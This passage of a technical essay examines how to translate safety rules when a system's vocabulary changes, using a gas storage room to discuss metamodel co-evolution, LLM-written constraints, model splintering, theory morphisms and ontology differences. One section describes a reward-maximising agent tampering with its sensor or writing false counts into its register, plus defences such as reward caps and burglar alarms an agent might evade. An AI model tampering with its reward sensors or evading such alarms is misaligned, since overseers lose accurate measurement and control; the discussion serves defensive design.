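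In the storage room, a template such as "every gas variable is at most 50" would help if a modeller added `gas_B`, because the tool would generate a limit for the new gas. But after the split of `gas`, the same template would limit each gas to 50 ppm separately, which is the laxer rule that the change record rejected. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance how a template should extend a rule to new variables.

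Even after all the old constraints are repaired, the new metamodel may need additional ones. In *Identifying Metamodel Inaccurate Structures During Metamodel/Constraint Co-Evolution*, Cherfa, Mesli-Kesraoui and colleagues (2021) studied the revision of UML's state machines from version 1.5 to 2.0. In version 1.5, only one kind of state could refer to a submachine, a state machine nested inside another. The revision moved this reference to the general class `State`, so every kind of state inherited it, including final states, where a machine stops. UML 2.0 therefore needed a new constraint that final states have no submachine. Version 1.5 had no such constraint to translate because its structure already ruled the case out.

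The official number of constraints rose from 30 to 49 in this revision, so repairing every old constraint one for one would still have left at least 19 to write. Cherfa and colleagues look for ten types of structure that often need constraints, drawn from an earlier study of ten metamodels with over 800 constraints. One type is an inherited feature that allows a wider range of values than the inheriting class needs. After each change, their method lists new structures of these types. A person then discards the harmless ones, and a tool proposes constraints for the rest.

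Safety rules can have similar gaps. Suppose the old metamodel allowed only storage rooms to contain gas cylinders, and a developer moves the `cylinders` link up to `Room` to simplify the diagram. Every old rule may survive unchanged, but a model can now include an office with cylinders, which no rule forbids. The old system's safety depended partly on what its metamodel could not express, so an engineer also needs to ask which newly possible states require a rule.

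### Language models under metamodel constraints

Recent work uses large language models to write or repair models and constraints, guided by the metamodel. *Optimizing Retrieval Augmented Generation for Object Constraint Language* (2025) deals with turning written requirements into OCL. Large metamodels are difficult to fit into a prompt, so a retrieval step selects the parts that seem relevant. Retrieval is therefore another step where a safety rule can lose a variable. If it returns `gas_A` but not `gas_B`, the language model may write a valid constraint that covers only `gas_A`.

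Ma, Lai and colleagues, in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, summarise an earlier system, PathOCL, which selects relevant classes and paths of links to include in the prompt. Trying several paths increased the share of constraints that compiled, but did less to make them express the intended meaning. *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?* (2026) treats failures at this task as a graph-reasoning problem, which is natural because an OCL expression follows links from one class to another.

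Ma and colleagues' own method for generating and repairing engineering models has two layers. While the language model is writing, the first layer excludes content that would violate certain constraints, such as a value of the wrong type. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) also applies a metamodel at this stage. The second layer checks the finished model with validation tools and returns any errors to the language model for repair.

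After each repair, the system also checks the model against the original task. Ma and colleagues explain why with an example from AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. Suppose the task requires a timer to start a piece of software every 10 milliseconds, and the generated timer refers to software that does not exist. Deleting the timer would remove the error, but also the required behaviour. A repair program that counted only errors would rate deleting the timer as highly as correcting it.

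All 60 AUTOSAR runs passed these checks. The railway tasks were harder. Only 23 of 72 runs succeeded at first, and repair raised the total to 51. The system identified the other 21 as failures. In a separate AUTOSAR test, Ma and colleagues introduced 100 known faults, and the system repaired all of them in one round.

These experiments change the model to satisfy fixed constraints, whereas a safety engineer has to change the constraints after the vocabulary changes. Research on updating existing material is also thinner than research on generating new material, at least for textual languages, where Zhang (2026) describes dedicated methods as scarce. Still, the check against the original task would be useful for rewriting constraints. If a language model removed the compile error about `gas` by deleting the limit, a test that the controller must reject an occupied room at 200 ppm would expose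 the deletion. Someone, preferably not the language model that rewrote the rule, would first have to express "200 ppm" in terms of `gas_A` and `gas_B`.

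## Choosing between translations that agree on every past case

Repair tools can offer several translations of the same rule, and old records may not help an engineer choose between them, because the translations can agree on every recorded case. In the storage room, the change record limits the combined concentration of the two gases to 50 ppm until a toxicologist gives an opinion. Suppose the toxicologist now reports that gas B is five times as harmful as gas A at the same concentration.

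### Two limits for two gases

Suppose also that when the site chose the 50 ppm limit, the gas in the room was always 90% A and 10% B. At the limit, the air contained 45 ppm of A and 5 ppm of B. If 1 ppm of A counts as one unit of harm and 1 ppm of B as five, the harm score was 45 + 5 × 5 = 70. The engineer can keep either the old limit on the total or the old level of harm:

`gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`

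`gas_A + 5 × gas_B ≤ 70`

With the usual mix, these rules agree at every concentration. A total of *T* ppm has a harm score of 0.9*T* + 5 × 0.1*T* = 1.4*T*, which is at most 70 exactly when *T* is at most 50. They disagree when the mix changes:

| Air in the room | Total | Sum rule | Harm score | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 ppm A, 5 ppm B | 50 | Allows | 70 | Allows |
| 25 ppm A, 25 ppm B | 50 | Allows | 150 | Forbids |
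| 50 ppm B | 50 | Allows | 250 | Forbids |
| 60 ppm A | 60 | Forbids | 60 | Allows |

At an even mix, the sum rule allows more than twice the harm the site originally accepted. The harm rule is laxer for pure gas A.

Many other rules fit the old cases equally well. For any *k* ≥ 0, `gas_A + k × gas_B ≤ 45 + 5k` gives the same results as the old rule for the usual mix. If *k* is 0, the rule limits gas A to 45 ppm and ignores gas B. More logs of the same mix would not rule out any of these rules.

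To choose, the engineer needs to know what the limit was for. If the site used it to detect leaking cylinders, the sum rule may be right, because 50 ppm of either gas indicates a leak. If it was meant to protect people's health, the engineer also needs to know how harmful the gases are relative to each other, what the mix was at the time, and where the number 50 came from. If a doctor chose it after seeing that people in this room stayed well at readings up to 50, a harm score of 70 was acceptable. But if somebody copied it from a published limit for pure gas A, the acceptable score was 50, and the right rule is `gas_A + 5 × gas_B ≤ 50`. That rule forbids the usual mix at 50 ppm, which the old rule allowed, so an engineer who insisted on matching past verdicts would reject it.

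The formula `gas ≤ 50` doesn't include the limit's purpose, the conditions under which it was set, or the evidence for the number. The change record should therefore include all three for each limit.

### Refinement, refactoring and splintering

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a formal account of this problem, which he calls model splintering. He later summarised the account in *"Generalised" models*. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he says model splintering happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down, as when physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light.

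In Armstrong's account, a model has three parts:

*M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*)

*F* is a set of features, each with a name and possible values, such as temperature, which can be any positive number. *E* is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model is meant to cover. *Q* is a probability distribution over *E* that predicts some features from others. For the ideal gas laws, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and the environments are the ordinary conditions in which those laws roughly hold.

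A new model *M*\* refines *M* if it covers at least the same environments and predicts at least as well by some chosen standard. To compare them, Armstrong uses a map *q* from some of the new environments to the old ones, with at least one new environment for each old one. This is an interpretation map that need not cover every new state. (Armstrong takes *q* as given, while Peter de Blanc has proposed a way to compute such a map from the models' behaviour.)

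Armstrong is mainly concerned with reward functions, which score states for an AI system. A safety rule is a simple case, with a score of 1 if the state is acceptable and 0 if not. A refactoring of an old reward *R* is a new reward *R*\* that gives the same score wherever *q* applies:

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

In the storage room, *q* adds the two concentrations. If *q* applies to every pair of concentrations, only the sum rule is a refactoring, because the harm rule disagrees with it at an even mix. If *q* applies only to the usual mix, which is all the old model was meant to cover, both rules are refactorings. The engineer therefore has to decide which mixes *q* applies to before checking which translations agree with the old model.

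Armstrong illustrates the choice with Eliezer Yudkowsky's imaginary factory, which sorts "rubes" from "bleggs". Rubes are smooth red cubes that do not glow in the dark, while bleggs are furry blue eggs that do. Suppose the old model has only colour and texture, and its reward counts red objects. A new model adds shape and glow. The new reward could count red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that do not glow, and each option would give the same total for any batch of ordinary rubes and bleggs. A stranger reward that adds 1 for a cube, ½ for smoothness and ½ for not glowing, then subtracts 1 for redness, would also match. It gives each rube 1 and each blegg 0, even though it penalises redness.

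Then somebody finds a red, dark, furry egg full of vanadium. It is a rube by colour and glow but a blegg by shape, texture and metal. The candidate rewards now disagree, though they agreed on every earlier object.

The ambiguity arises when an object has only some of the features that used to occur together. Extra features alone do not cause it. For example, if the new model just distinguishes red from reddish purple, and objects of both colours are otherwise ordinary rubes, the engineer can count them all as rubes.

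Under the definition so far, the reward would be ambiguous on almost any enlarged set of environments, because "count every red object except this one" is also a refactoring if the excluded object is new. Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which are simple in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if there is no single natural refactoring, for example because several exist and disagree.

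He acknowledges that a lot depends on what "simple" means, and that the choice of features affects it. In the storage room, the sum rule looks simpler than the harm rule. But if the toxicologist adds a variable `harm`, defined as `gas_A + 5 × gas_B`, the harm rule becomes `harm ≤ 70`, which is shorter than the sum rule. An engineer could make either rule look more natural by choosing the variables. Preferring simple rules can also exclude a sensible exception, such as a rube in a display case that the factory doesn't want sorted.

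The formalism is more useful for exposing gaps in a change record. A later version replaces *q* with a relation, so it can handle changes such as the redefinition of `occupied`. Armstrong requires that the new model give any set of new environments a probability no higher than the old model gives to all the old environments related to it, and the same in the other direction. If "reader offline" has no related old state, the old probability is zero, so the condition fails if the new model gives any chance of the reader being offline. The failure shows the engineer that an entry is missing, but the condition cannot determine which old states belong in it. Armstrong lists among the formalism's weaknesses that features fit poorly with the rest of the mathematics and that improvements to *Q* have no place in it. He thinks these weaknesses make transitions between models harder to understand than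 he wanted.

### Why to translate from the original setting

A series of natural refactorings can hide a choice that a single translation would reveal. Suppose a model represents only colour, and in its training environment every red object is a cube and every blue one is an egg. The reward counts red objects. An engineer first moves the model to a wider environment, where colour and shape vary independently. The reward still counts red objects, because the model still represents only colour. When the engineer then adds shape as a feature, counting red objects is still the natural choice.

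If the engineer instead translates directly from the training environment to the final model, they can't tell whether the original reward counted red objects or cubes, because nothing in the training environment favours either. Each step in the series had an obvious answer only because the intermediate model had no variable for shape. Natural refactoring is therefore not transitive. Armstrong concludes that an AI system should look for splintering relative to its original training environment rather than an earlier translation.

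The same thing could happen in the storage room over three years:

1. The site sets `gas ≤ 50` when all its gas is 90% A and 10% B.
2. It buys cylinders from new suppliers, and the mix starts to vary. The model still has one gas variable, so nobody changes the rule.
3. Chemists split `gas` into `gas_A` and `gas_B`.

An engineer who starts from the second year's model will probably choose the sum rule, because that model covered every mix and a reading of 50 was acceptable for all of them. To see that the limit could equally have been about harm, the engineer needs to start from the first year's model and know that year's conditions, which a record of only the latest change would omit.

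However, if a toxicologist had examined the new suppliers' gas in the second year and approved 50 ppm for any mix, that approval would count as a new original setting. Leaving a rule unchanged while circumstances change does not count as one.

### "Mass" after relativity

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in old theories. In relativity, "proper mass" is the same for every observer, while "relativistic mass" grows with an object's speed. The two are practically equal at everyday speeds, so Newton's followers had no reason to distinguish them. Hartry Field discussed the case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially referred" to both. (Field's own term is partial denotation.)

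On his account, an old sentence is true if it is true on every candidate reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A parked lorry has more mass than a parked bicycle" is true on both readings. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "an object's mass does not depend on its speed" is true only of proper mass. Joining the last two sentences with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both readings, because neither quantity has both properties.

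Field gives an older example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, "heavier than" could have meant having more mass or more weight. People applied it almost entirely to objects at the Earth's surface, where the two comparisons agree. A rule against lifting anything heavier than a certain stone would have been unambiguous there, but not for an astronaut on the Moon.

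Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, thinks such problems are less common than they seem. He accepts that nothing settles exactly which assumptions of a theory define its terms, but argues that this imprecision does not normally make it unclear what a term refers to. This gives a safety engineer reason to look for a reachable state in which the readings differ before spending time choosing between them. If cylinders of pure B could never enter the storage room and the mix were fixed, the sum rule and the harm rule would be equally good.

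Field's rule sorts the storage room's states into three groups. "The air is within the limit" is true of 20 ppm of A and 2 ppm of B, and false of 60 ppm of each. It is neither true nor false of 25 ppm of each, because the sum rule accepts this state and the harm rule rejects it. The controller still has to decide how to run the fans in that state, whereas a historian could leave the sentence without a truth value.

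The choice of translation also affects people covered by only one of the candidates. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of an AI system told to promote happiness, and of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. If the system's designers decide that these people lack "true happiness", the system may freely sacrifice their happiness to its other goals. A quantity dropped from a safety specification loses its protection, whereas a physicist who reserves the word "mass" for one quantity can still measure the other.

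### Requiring every reading

The cautious way to apply Field's rule is to allow a state only if it is acceptable on every reading. This resembles an under-approximation after a merge, except that here the engineer knows the state and is unsure what the rule meant.

Requiring the controller to satisfy both the sum rule and the harm rule works well for the two gases. An even mix may then total at most about 23 ppm. Clean air satisfies both rules, and the fans can provide it. Even requiring the whole family of rules with different values of *k* leaves room to operate, because a state satisfies all of them exactly when gas A is at most 45 ppm and gas B is at most 5 ppm.

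The engineer still has to limit the list of readings. For any state that has never occurred, there is a rule that matches every past verdict and forbids that state. If such contrived rules count, the system may never do anything new. Requiring the system to satisfy every reading is therefore practical only with some standard for which readings are natural, despite the problems with defining one.

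Even two sensible readings can leave no permitted action if they require opposite things. Suppose the site has a rule that, during a gas alarm, the door must be unlocked if the room is occupied and locked if it is not. While everyone carried a badge and kept moving, the motion detector and the badge reader always agreed. Then the alarm sounds when there is a badge in the room but no motion. The door must be locked if "occupied" means motion and unlocked if it means a badge, so it cannot satisfy both readings. Prohibitions can usually be combined as long as some safe state satisfies them all, but obligations need to be checked against each other.

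The engineer should also apply each reading to the whole specification, rather than use different readings for different rules. Suppose the fans must run when the room is occupied and an air purifier must run when it is not. On that same night, when badges show someone in the room but no motion is detected, enforcing both readings makes both machines run. But if the fans go by motion and the purifier goes by badges, neither runs, although each follows its rule under the reading it uses.

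### Weighing readings, asking the authors, or stopping

Giving each reading a weight avoids the deadlock over the door. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the badge reading is right. Locking someone in with toxic gas is much worse than letting some gas into the corridor. If the first error is assigned a loss of 1,000 and the second a loss of 10, locking the door has an expected loss of 100 and unlocking it has an expected loss of 9, so the door should be unlocked. Weights also prevent one far-fetched reading from ruling out every option.

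The weights are hard to set. Normally an engineer could start with a guess and improve it with evidence, but all the readings agree on the past verdicts, so those verdicts leave their relative weights unchanged. The final weights may be little more than the initial guess. The costs are also a judgement, and an error in the weights or the costs can permit something that the people who wrote the specification would have ruled out at once.

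The people who wrote the specification may have the missing information, so it is often best to ask them when there is time. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so Armstrong suggests that an AI system ask for it when its reward splinters, which is when it is most useful. The question should describe a state on which the translations disagree. "Is 25 ppm of each gas acceptable when people are in the room?" is easier to answer reliably than "Did you mean the sum or the weighted sum?"

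Sometimes the authors will not know. The person who set the limit may never have heard of gas B. Other preferences were never definite enough to settle the question. Armstrong's example is a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties are strong but underdefined. Before Yugoslavia broke up, that person might not have known which loyalty should win. In such a case, the authors have to make a new decision, and the change record should present it as one.

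The remaining option is to stop until someone chooses between the translations. Armstrong proposes that AI systems become more conservative when their rewards splinter, and very conservative when they splinter badly. In the storage room, this could mean operating as usual with the old mix and keeping people out whenever the two rules disagree. The delay gives someone time to find out what the limit was for, without relying on invented weights. But it only helps if stopping is safe. Switching off the fans is not safe, and a door has to open or stay shut before anyone could meet to discuss it. Frequent stops will also tempt operators to disable the check.

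For the two gases, I therefore expect most engineers to impose both limits at once and then ask the toxicologist and the site's managers for a permanent rule. For the door, they would have to choose a default in advance, probably unlocked, because the alarm may sound when nobody is available to ask.

### Writing the rule over sensors

Koen Holtman suggests avoiding the problem by defining goals only over sensor readings and actuator commands, which can stay the same while the rest of the model changes. In his *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), one function extracts sensor readings from the real state and another extracts the corresponding readings from the model's state. The two sets of readings must approximately agree before and after every possible action. The rest of the model can then be almost a black box, because the reward depends only on the extracted readings.

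A storage-room rule of this kind would be "the wall sensor reads at most 50". Nobody would need to translate it after discovering a second gas. But the sensor reads 50 for an even mix, so the rule would still allow a harm score of 150. Defining the rule over the sensor amounts to choosing the sum rule without considering the alternatives. The rule is also stable only until the sensor is replaced, because the new one may respond differently to gas B.

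*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* acknowledges that a sensor reading is a proxy. In its example, a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to an agent's computer, and the agent gets a reward for each paperclip counted. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, but also by altering the sensor or writing a higher number directly into the computer. Holtman describes such an agent as optimising register values, which is not always the same as optimising paperclip production.

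He proposes several defences. One caps the reward for each time step, so that a false count of billions is worth no more than a high but plausible output. Another surrounds the sensor and the computer with burglar alarms and subtracts a penalty if anything sets them off. If the penalty is 200 times the agent's maximum possible gain, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms is not worth trying, because its expected penalty is twice that gain. But the alarms are sensors too, and an agent might find a way past them that their designers overlooked.

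Armstrong would treat "there is a paperclip" and "the sensor reports a paperclip" as two features that always agreed in training. Once the model allows them to differ, the reward splinters, and the system should ask its designers which one they meant. This works only if the system has a feature for real paperclips, which a reward defined only over sensors does not require. In the storage room, the site could keep the sensor rule as a backup, since it keeps working after any revision, and add the harm rule to protect people. The harm rule would still need translating whenever the gases in the model changed.

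## Checking a translation by logic: theory morphisms and conservative extensions

After an engineer has chosen a translation, a program can check parts of it by proof. It can test whether the old theory's statements still hold in the new theory, and whether the new theory implies anything about the old terms that the old theory did not. A theory here is a vocabulary, a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A safety engineer's axioms include the safety rules and facts about gases, sensors and machines.

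### Translating sentences and models

By the late 1970s, computer scientists were writing specifications in many different logics. In *Institutions* (1992), Goguen and Burstall defined the institution, a concept broad enough to cover them. An institution has vocabularies, sentences written in them, models that interpret the vocabularies, and a relation that determines which models satisfy which sentences. It also has mappings between vocabularies, called signature morphisms.

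A signature morphism *σ* sends each old symbol to a new one. Replacing every symbol in an old sentence *e* gives the translated sentence *σ*(*e*). Models travel the other way. A new model *m*′ becomes an old model, its reduct *m*′|*σ*, in which each old symbol has the meaning that *m*′ gives to its replacement. The reduct plays the same role as Delta's old view of a new database. Goguen and Burstall require the two directions to agree, which they call the satisfaction condition:

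*m*′ ⊨ *σ*(*e*) if and only if *m*′|*σ* ⊨ *e*

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, a new model satisfies the translated sentence exactly when its reduct satisfies the original.

In the storage room, the old symbol `gas` corresponds to the expression `gas_A + gas_B`. Goguen and Burstall call a mapping from symbols to expressions a derivor. A new state with 45 ppm of A, 8 ppm of B and a silent alarm has a reduct in which `gas` is 53 and the alarm is silent. The old sentence, "if gas is above 50, the alarm sounds", is false in the reduct, and the translated sentence, "if `gas_A + gas_B` is above 50, the alarm sounds", is false in the new state.

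Goguen and Burstall show that first-order logic and several other logics satisfy the condition for every signature morphism, so an engineer who uses one of them need not check it for each translation. For the same reason, the condition cannot distinguish a good translation from a bad one. It still holds if someone maps `gas` to `gas_A` and forgets gas B.

The satisfaction condition can hold even when merging variables leaves a safety rule with no effect. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory* maps two true-or-false symbols to one, so the sentence "not the first, and the second" becomes "not *p*, and *p*", a contradiction. Suppose the storage room has a rule that a rescue alarm must sound if there is a badge but no motion. If a modeller merges `motion` and `badge` into `present`, the rule becomes "if someone is present and not present, sound the rescue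 alarm". Every state satisfies this rule, so it no longer requires an alarm for a collapsed worker. The satisfaction condition still holds because no new state has a reduct in which motion and badge differ.

### Theory morphisms and the alarm

A theory morphism is a signature morphism that turns every theorem of the old theory into a theorem of the new one. The old theory has infinitely many theorems, but Goguen and Burstall prove that checking the axioms is enough. This follows from the satisfaction condition. If the new theory proves all the translated axioms, then the reduct of any model of the new theory satisfies the old axioms and therefore every old theorem, so the model itself satisfies the translations of those theorems.

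Suppose the old theory of the storage room contains this axiom:

`gas > 50 → alarm`

The new theory has a new alarm, which goes off at a separate level for each gas:

`alarm ↔ (gas_A > 50 or gas_B > 10)`

Under the map `gas = gas_A + gas_B`, the translated axiom is `gas_A + gas_B > 50 → alarm`. To check it, a solver searches for a state in which the total is above 50 and the alarm is silent. It can return the state above, with 45 ppm of A and 8 ppm of B, where the total is 53 but neither gas has reached its own alarm level. This counterexample shows that the translation is not a theory morphism.

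The counterexample could mean that the map is wrong, that the new alarm levels are too high, or that the old axiom is no longer worth keeping. The earlier toxicology helps decide which. If gas B is five times as harmful as gas A, the state has a harm score of 45 + 5 × 8 = 85, above the 70 that the site originally accepted. The alarm should sound whether the old limit was on the total or on harm, so the new levels need to change.

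If the alarm levels are *a* for gas A and *b* for gas B, the highest total that leaves the alarm silent is *a* + *b*. The translation passes exactly when *a* + *b* is at most 50. Lowering the level for A to 40 is enough to pass. But 40 ppm of A and 10 ppm of B have a harm score of 90, so an alarm that passes the check can still be too lax to protect people's health. Levels of 40 and 6 would satisfy both limits.

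Some old axioms should fail the check. If the old theory stated that two rooms with the same gas reading are equally dangerous, the discovery of gas B refuted that axiom, and no accurate translation can preserve it. The engineer should list such axioms in the change record with the reason for dropping them, preferably before running the check. Otherwise the engineer may be tempted to drop any axiom that fails.

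Research tools can organise these checks for larger theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hets as an environment for the specification language CASL that works with several logics and translations between them. A CASL user declares a supposed theory morphism as a "view", and Hets generates the proof tasks and passes them to theorem provers. In MMT, developed by Florian Rabe and colleagues, a view maps each old axiom to a proof in the new theory, and the system checks each proof. Both tools take the map from the user, so they would accept a correct proof about a badly chosen map.

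### New consequences in old words

A theory morphism guarantees that the new theory keeps the old theorems, but the new theory may prove additional statements in the old vocabulary. If it proves none, it is a conservative extension of the old theory.

The simplest case is a definitional extension, which only adds symbols with explicit definitions. If an engineer adds `gas` back to the new theory, defined as `gas_A + gas_B`, every model of the new theory gives `gas` exactly one value. Anyone can replace `gas` with its definition, so it adds no information about the two gases. The engineer can then ask whether the extended theory is a conservative extension of the old one.

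Suppose the old theory's only axiom about possible readings is that `gas` is never negative. The new theory has the same axiom for each of the two gases. Every old reading is still possible, since all of it could be gas A, so the extension is conservative. Then chemists add an axiom that the cylinders can never produce more than 40 ppm of A or 30 ppm of B. The combined theory now proves `gas ≤ 70`, which the old theory did not, so the extension is no longer conservative.

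This may be a real discovery. If so, it implies a prediction in the old vocabulary that we can test against old records, and a single reliable reading of 90 would refute it. But it also makes some safety rules vacuous. A rule for evacuating the building at 100 ppm now holds in every possible state, even if the controller has no evacuation procedure. Before relying on the chemists' limit, an engineer should find out whether it still applies when a valve breaks.

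*Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) proposed conservativity as a test for revised ontologies. Its example starts with a small ontology in which every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special service that takes an integer and an array, and states that integers are not arrays. This changes nothing in the old vocabulary. The developer then adds that the special service also needs a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. This rules out a special service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which the ontology previously allowed. A program can report the description of that excluded service as a "witness" of the change, and the developer then decides whether the change was intended.

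Ghilardi and colleagues accept that it sometimes is, so they also consider a weaker test that protects only a chosen part of the vocabulary. In the storage room, an engineer might protect the words in the safety rules and let chemists draw new conclusions about everything else. The protected words should include those for hazards as well as safeguards, since a new theorem that a hazard never occurs can make a rule about that hazard trivially true.

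The same idea applies to an alignment, which matches terms in two ontologies. The conservativity principle is that an alignment should not create new relations between terms of the same original ontology. Suppose one catalogue distinguishes `staff` from `visitor`, and another has only `badge_holder`. If a tool records both as exact matches for `badge_holder`, the combined ontology implies that all visitors are staff. Solimando, Jiménez-Ruiz and Guerrini published algorithms for minimising such violations. Some violations are correct, though. If two old codes turn out to be duplicates, a correct alignment should imply that they are equivalent.

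### How hard conservativity is to check

Whether a program can check conservativity depends on the language the theories are written in. Description logics are restricted languages for ontologies, and making them slightly more expressive can make conservativity much harder to check. The table combines results from Ghilardi and colleagues with those in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007), *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2017) and *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation* (Jung and Knorr, 2025).

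| Language | What it can express | Time to decide conservativity |
|---|---|---|
| EL | "And", and "has a part that is an engine" | Exponential |
| ALC | EL with "not", "or" and "has only" | Doubly exponential |
| ALCQI | ALC with counting and reversed relations | Doubly exponential |
| ALCO | ALC with names for individuals | At least triply exponential |
| ALCQIO | All of the above | Undecidable |
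| Two-variable guarded fragment | First-order sentences with two variables and restricted quantifiers | Doubly exponential |
| First-order logic | Unrestricted "for all" and "there exists" | Undecidable |

Doubly exponential time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the input. That is about 4 billion when *n* is 5 and 18 quintillion when *n* is 6. These are worst cases. For small revisions in ALC, Ghilardi and colleagues found a better bound, which is doubly exponential in the size of the additions but only singly exponential in the size of the original ontology. The better bound does not hold if the test protects only part of the vocabulary.

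A stronger notion of conservativity requires that every old model can be completed into a new one by interpreting the added symbols. A safety engineer may want this because it means no old situation has become impossible. But Lutz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether it holds, even for ALC.

The weaker notion can miss such a loss because it covers only differences that the language can express. Adapting an example from Jung and colleagues, suppose the old theory describes which rooms are adjacent. The new theory also assigns each room to one of two ventilation circuits and requires adjacent rooms to be on different circuits, which is impossible in a building with three mutually adjacent rooms. First-order logic can express "there are three mutually adjacent rooms", so the extension isn't conservative in that logic. In the guarded fragment, where every quantifier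 must range over things linked by a stated relation, no sentence about adjacency alone can express the difference, so a program using that language would report that the revision was safe.

### Comparing versions of SNOMED CT

When an extension is not conservative, or a new version has deleted some axioms, the engineer needs to know which consequences changed. The logical difference from one version to another is the set of statements in their shared vocabulary that follow from the second but not from the first. Computing it in both directions shows which statements the revision gained and which it lost. Konev, Walther and Wolter gave an efficient algorithm for EL and tried it on versions of SNOMED CT.

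If the logical difference contains any statements, it contains infinitely many, so a tool has to summarise it. *Tracking Logical Difference in Large-Scale Ontologies* (Zhao, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2019) does this in two steps. The first step, called "forgetting", removes the terms that occur only in the new version while keeping the strongest consequences in the shared vocabulary. A reasoner then tests which of those consequences the old version already implied, and the ones it didn't imply are the witnesses.

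They compared the July 2017 international edition of SNOMED CT with three others:

| Comparison | New concepts to forget | Time to forget new terms | New consequences reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2017 | 10,696 | 69 seconds | 8,496 |
| July 2017 to the Canadian edition | 1,700 | 8 seconds | 0 |
| July 2017 to the Australian edition | 102,880 | 67 minutes | 42,920 |

The Canadian edition added 1,700 concepts without changing what the international edition implied about the existing ones. In the comparison of the January and July editions, about three quarters of the new consequences did not appear as axioms in the July edition. They followed only from several axioms together, so comparing the files would have missed them.

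Alghamdi, Schmidt and Gao (2023), in *Focus Set Semantic Differences*, observe that sets of this size are difficult for experts to analyse. Their method lets the user choose some concepts, extracts a small ontology about those concepts from each version, and compares the extracts.

Their example shows why this helps. In the old version, the renal artery is a kind of vascular structure of the kidney, which is a kind of kidney. The new version moves vascular structures of the kidney under abdominal organs. A full comparison shows that these structures are no longer classified as kidneys, but doesn't list the same change for the renal artery. If the user selects both acute renal failure syndrome and renal artery stenosis (a narrowing of that artery), the method shows that the renal artery is no longer classified as a kidney.

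The loss was an improvement because the old version implied that every narrowed renal artery was a case of acute renal failure. This followed from the example's definition of acute renal failure syndrome as any disease located in a kidney. An alert for renal failure would therefore have covered patients with a narrowed renal artery before the update but not after it, even though the names and identifiers of the concepts in the alert had not changed. A safety engineer could use the same method with the specification's terms as the selected concepts.

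CEX2.5, which Konev, Ludwig and Wolter describe in *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, works on simpler ontologies, close to EL. It took about 11 minutes to compare versions of SNOMED CT from 2009 and 2010, or 17 minutes when it also gave examples of each difference. Across all their experiments, it produced 687,813 examples, which averaged six terms in length and reached at most 98. In theory, the shortest example can be exponentially long, but most of these were short enough for a person to read.

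CEX2.5 also compares answers to database queries, which can reveal more differences. Suppose an old ontology implies that every shift has one person who is both its supervisor and its first-aider, while the new one implies only that every shift has a supervisor and a first-aider. A query for one person in both roles can detect this difference, which statements in the ontology language cannot express. Between two versions of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, the program found 289 terms whose consequences differed for simple queries about individuals, and 1,747 for richer queries like this one. A tool should therefore compare versions in a language at least as expressive as that of the safety rules.

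Gonçalves, Parsia and Sattler note that computing such differences is undecidable for logics such as SROIQ, the basis of the current version of OWL. A program can still search for differences in those logics, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

### Wrong translations that pass

A theory morphism can be trivial. Suppose the only old axiom about `occupied` is the original safety rule, `occupied → gas ≤ 50`. Translating `occupied` as "false" makes the rule a theorem whatever the controller does. So does translating it as `gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`, because the rule then has the same statement on both sides of the arrow. An inconsistent new theory proves every sentence, so every translation into it passes. The engineer should first confirm that the new theory has at least one model.

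Checking conservativity as well exposes these two translations of `occupied`. Under the first, the new theory proves that the room is never occupied. Under the second, it proves that the room is occupied whenever the gas is at most 50 ppm. The old theory proved neither, and anyone who knows the room would reject both. But `badge_present` can pass both checks, because the old theory says very little about `occupied`. Its axiom never stated what makes a room occupied, so the new theory can keep the rule and add no new consequences about `occupied`, yet still miss a visitor without a badge.

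Symmetry causes a different problem. French (2021), in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms*, gives the example of gas diffusion and the spread of heat, which obey equations of the same form. If *u* is the concentration at each point and *D* is a positive constant, then

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*u*

The equation also holds if *u* is temperature. If the old theory contained only this equation, a translation from concentration to temperature would preserve every theorem and could add none. It would also turn a limit of 50 ppm into a limit of 50 degrees without a logical error. French, following Bas van Fraassen, argues that the two theories differ in what scientists use them to represent, which the shared mathematics leaves out.

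Loebe (2015), in *Ontological Semantics*, finds a vicious circle in comparing two formal terms by translating both into a third, shared ontology that has only a formal semantics. People use the shared ontology to decide whether the two terms mean the same thing, but they then face the same question about the ontology's own terms. Even with another layer of axioms, they would still need designations like Jackson's, which describe how to recognise what a term refers to.

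### Whether more axioms would help

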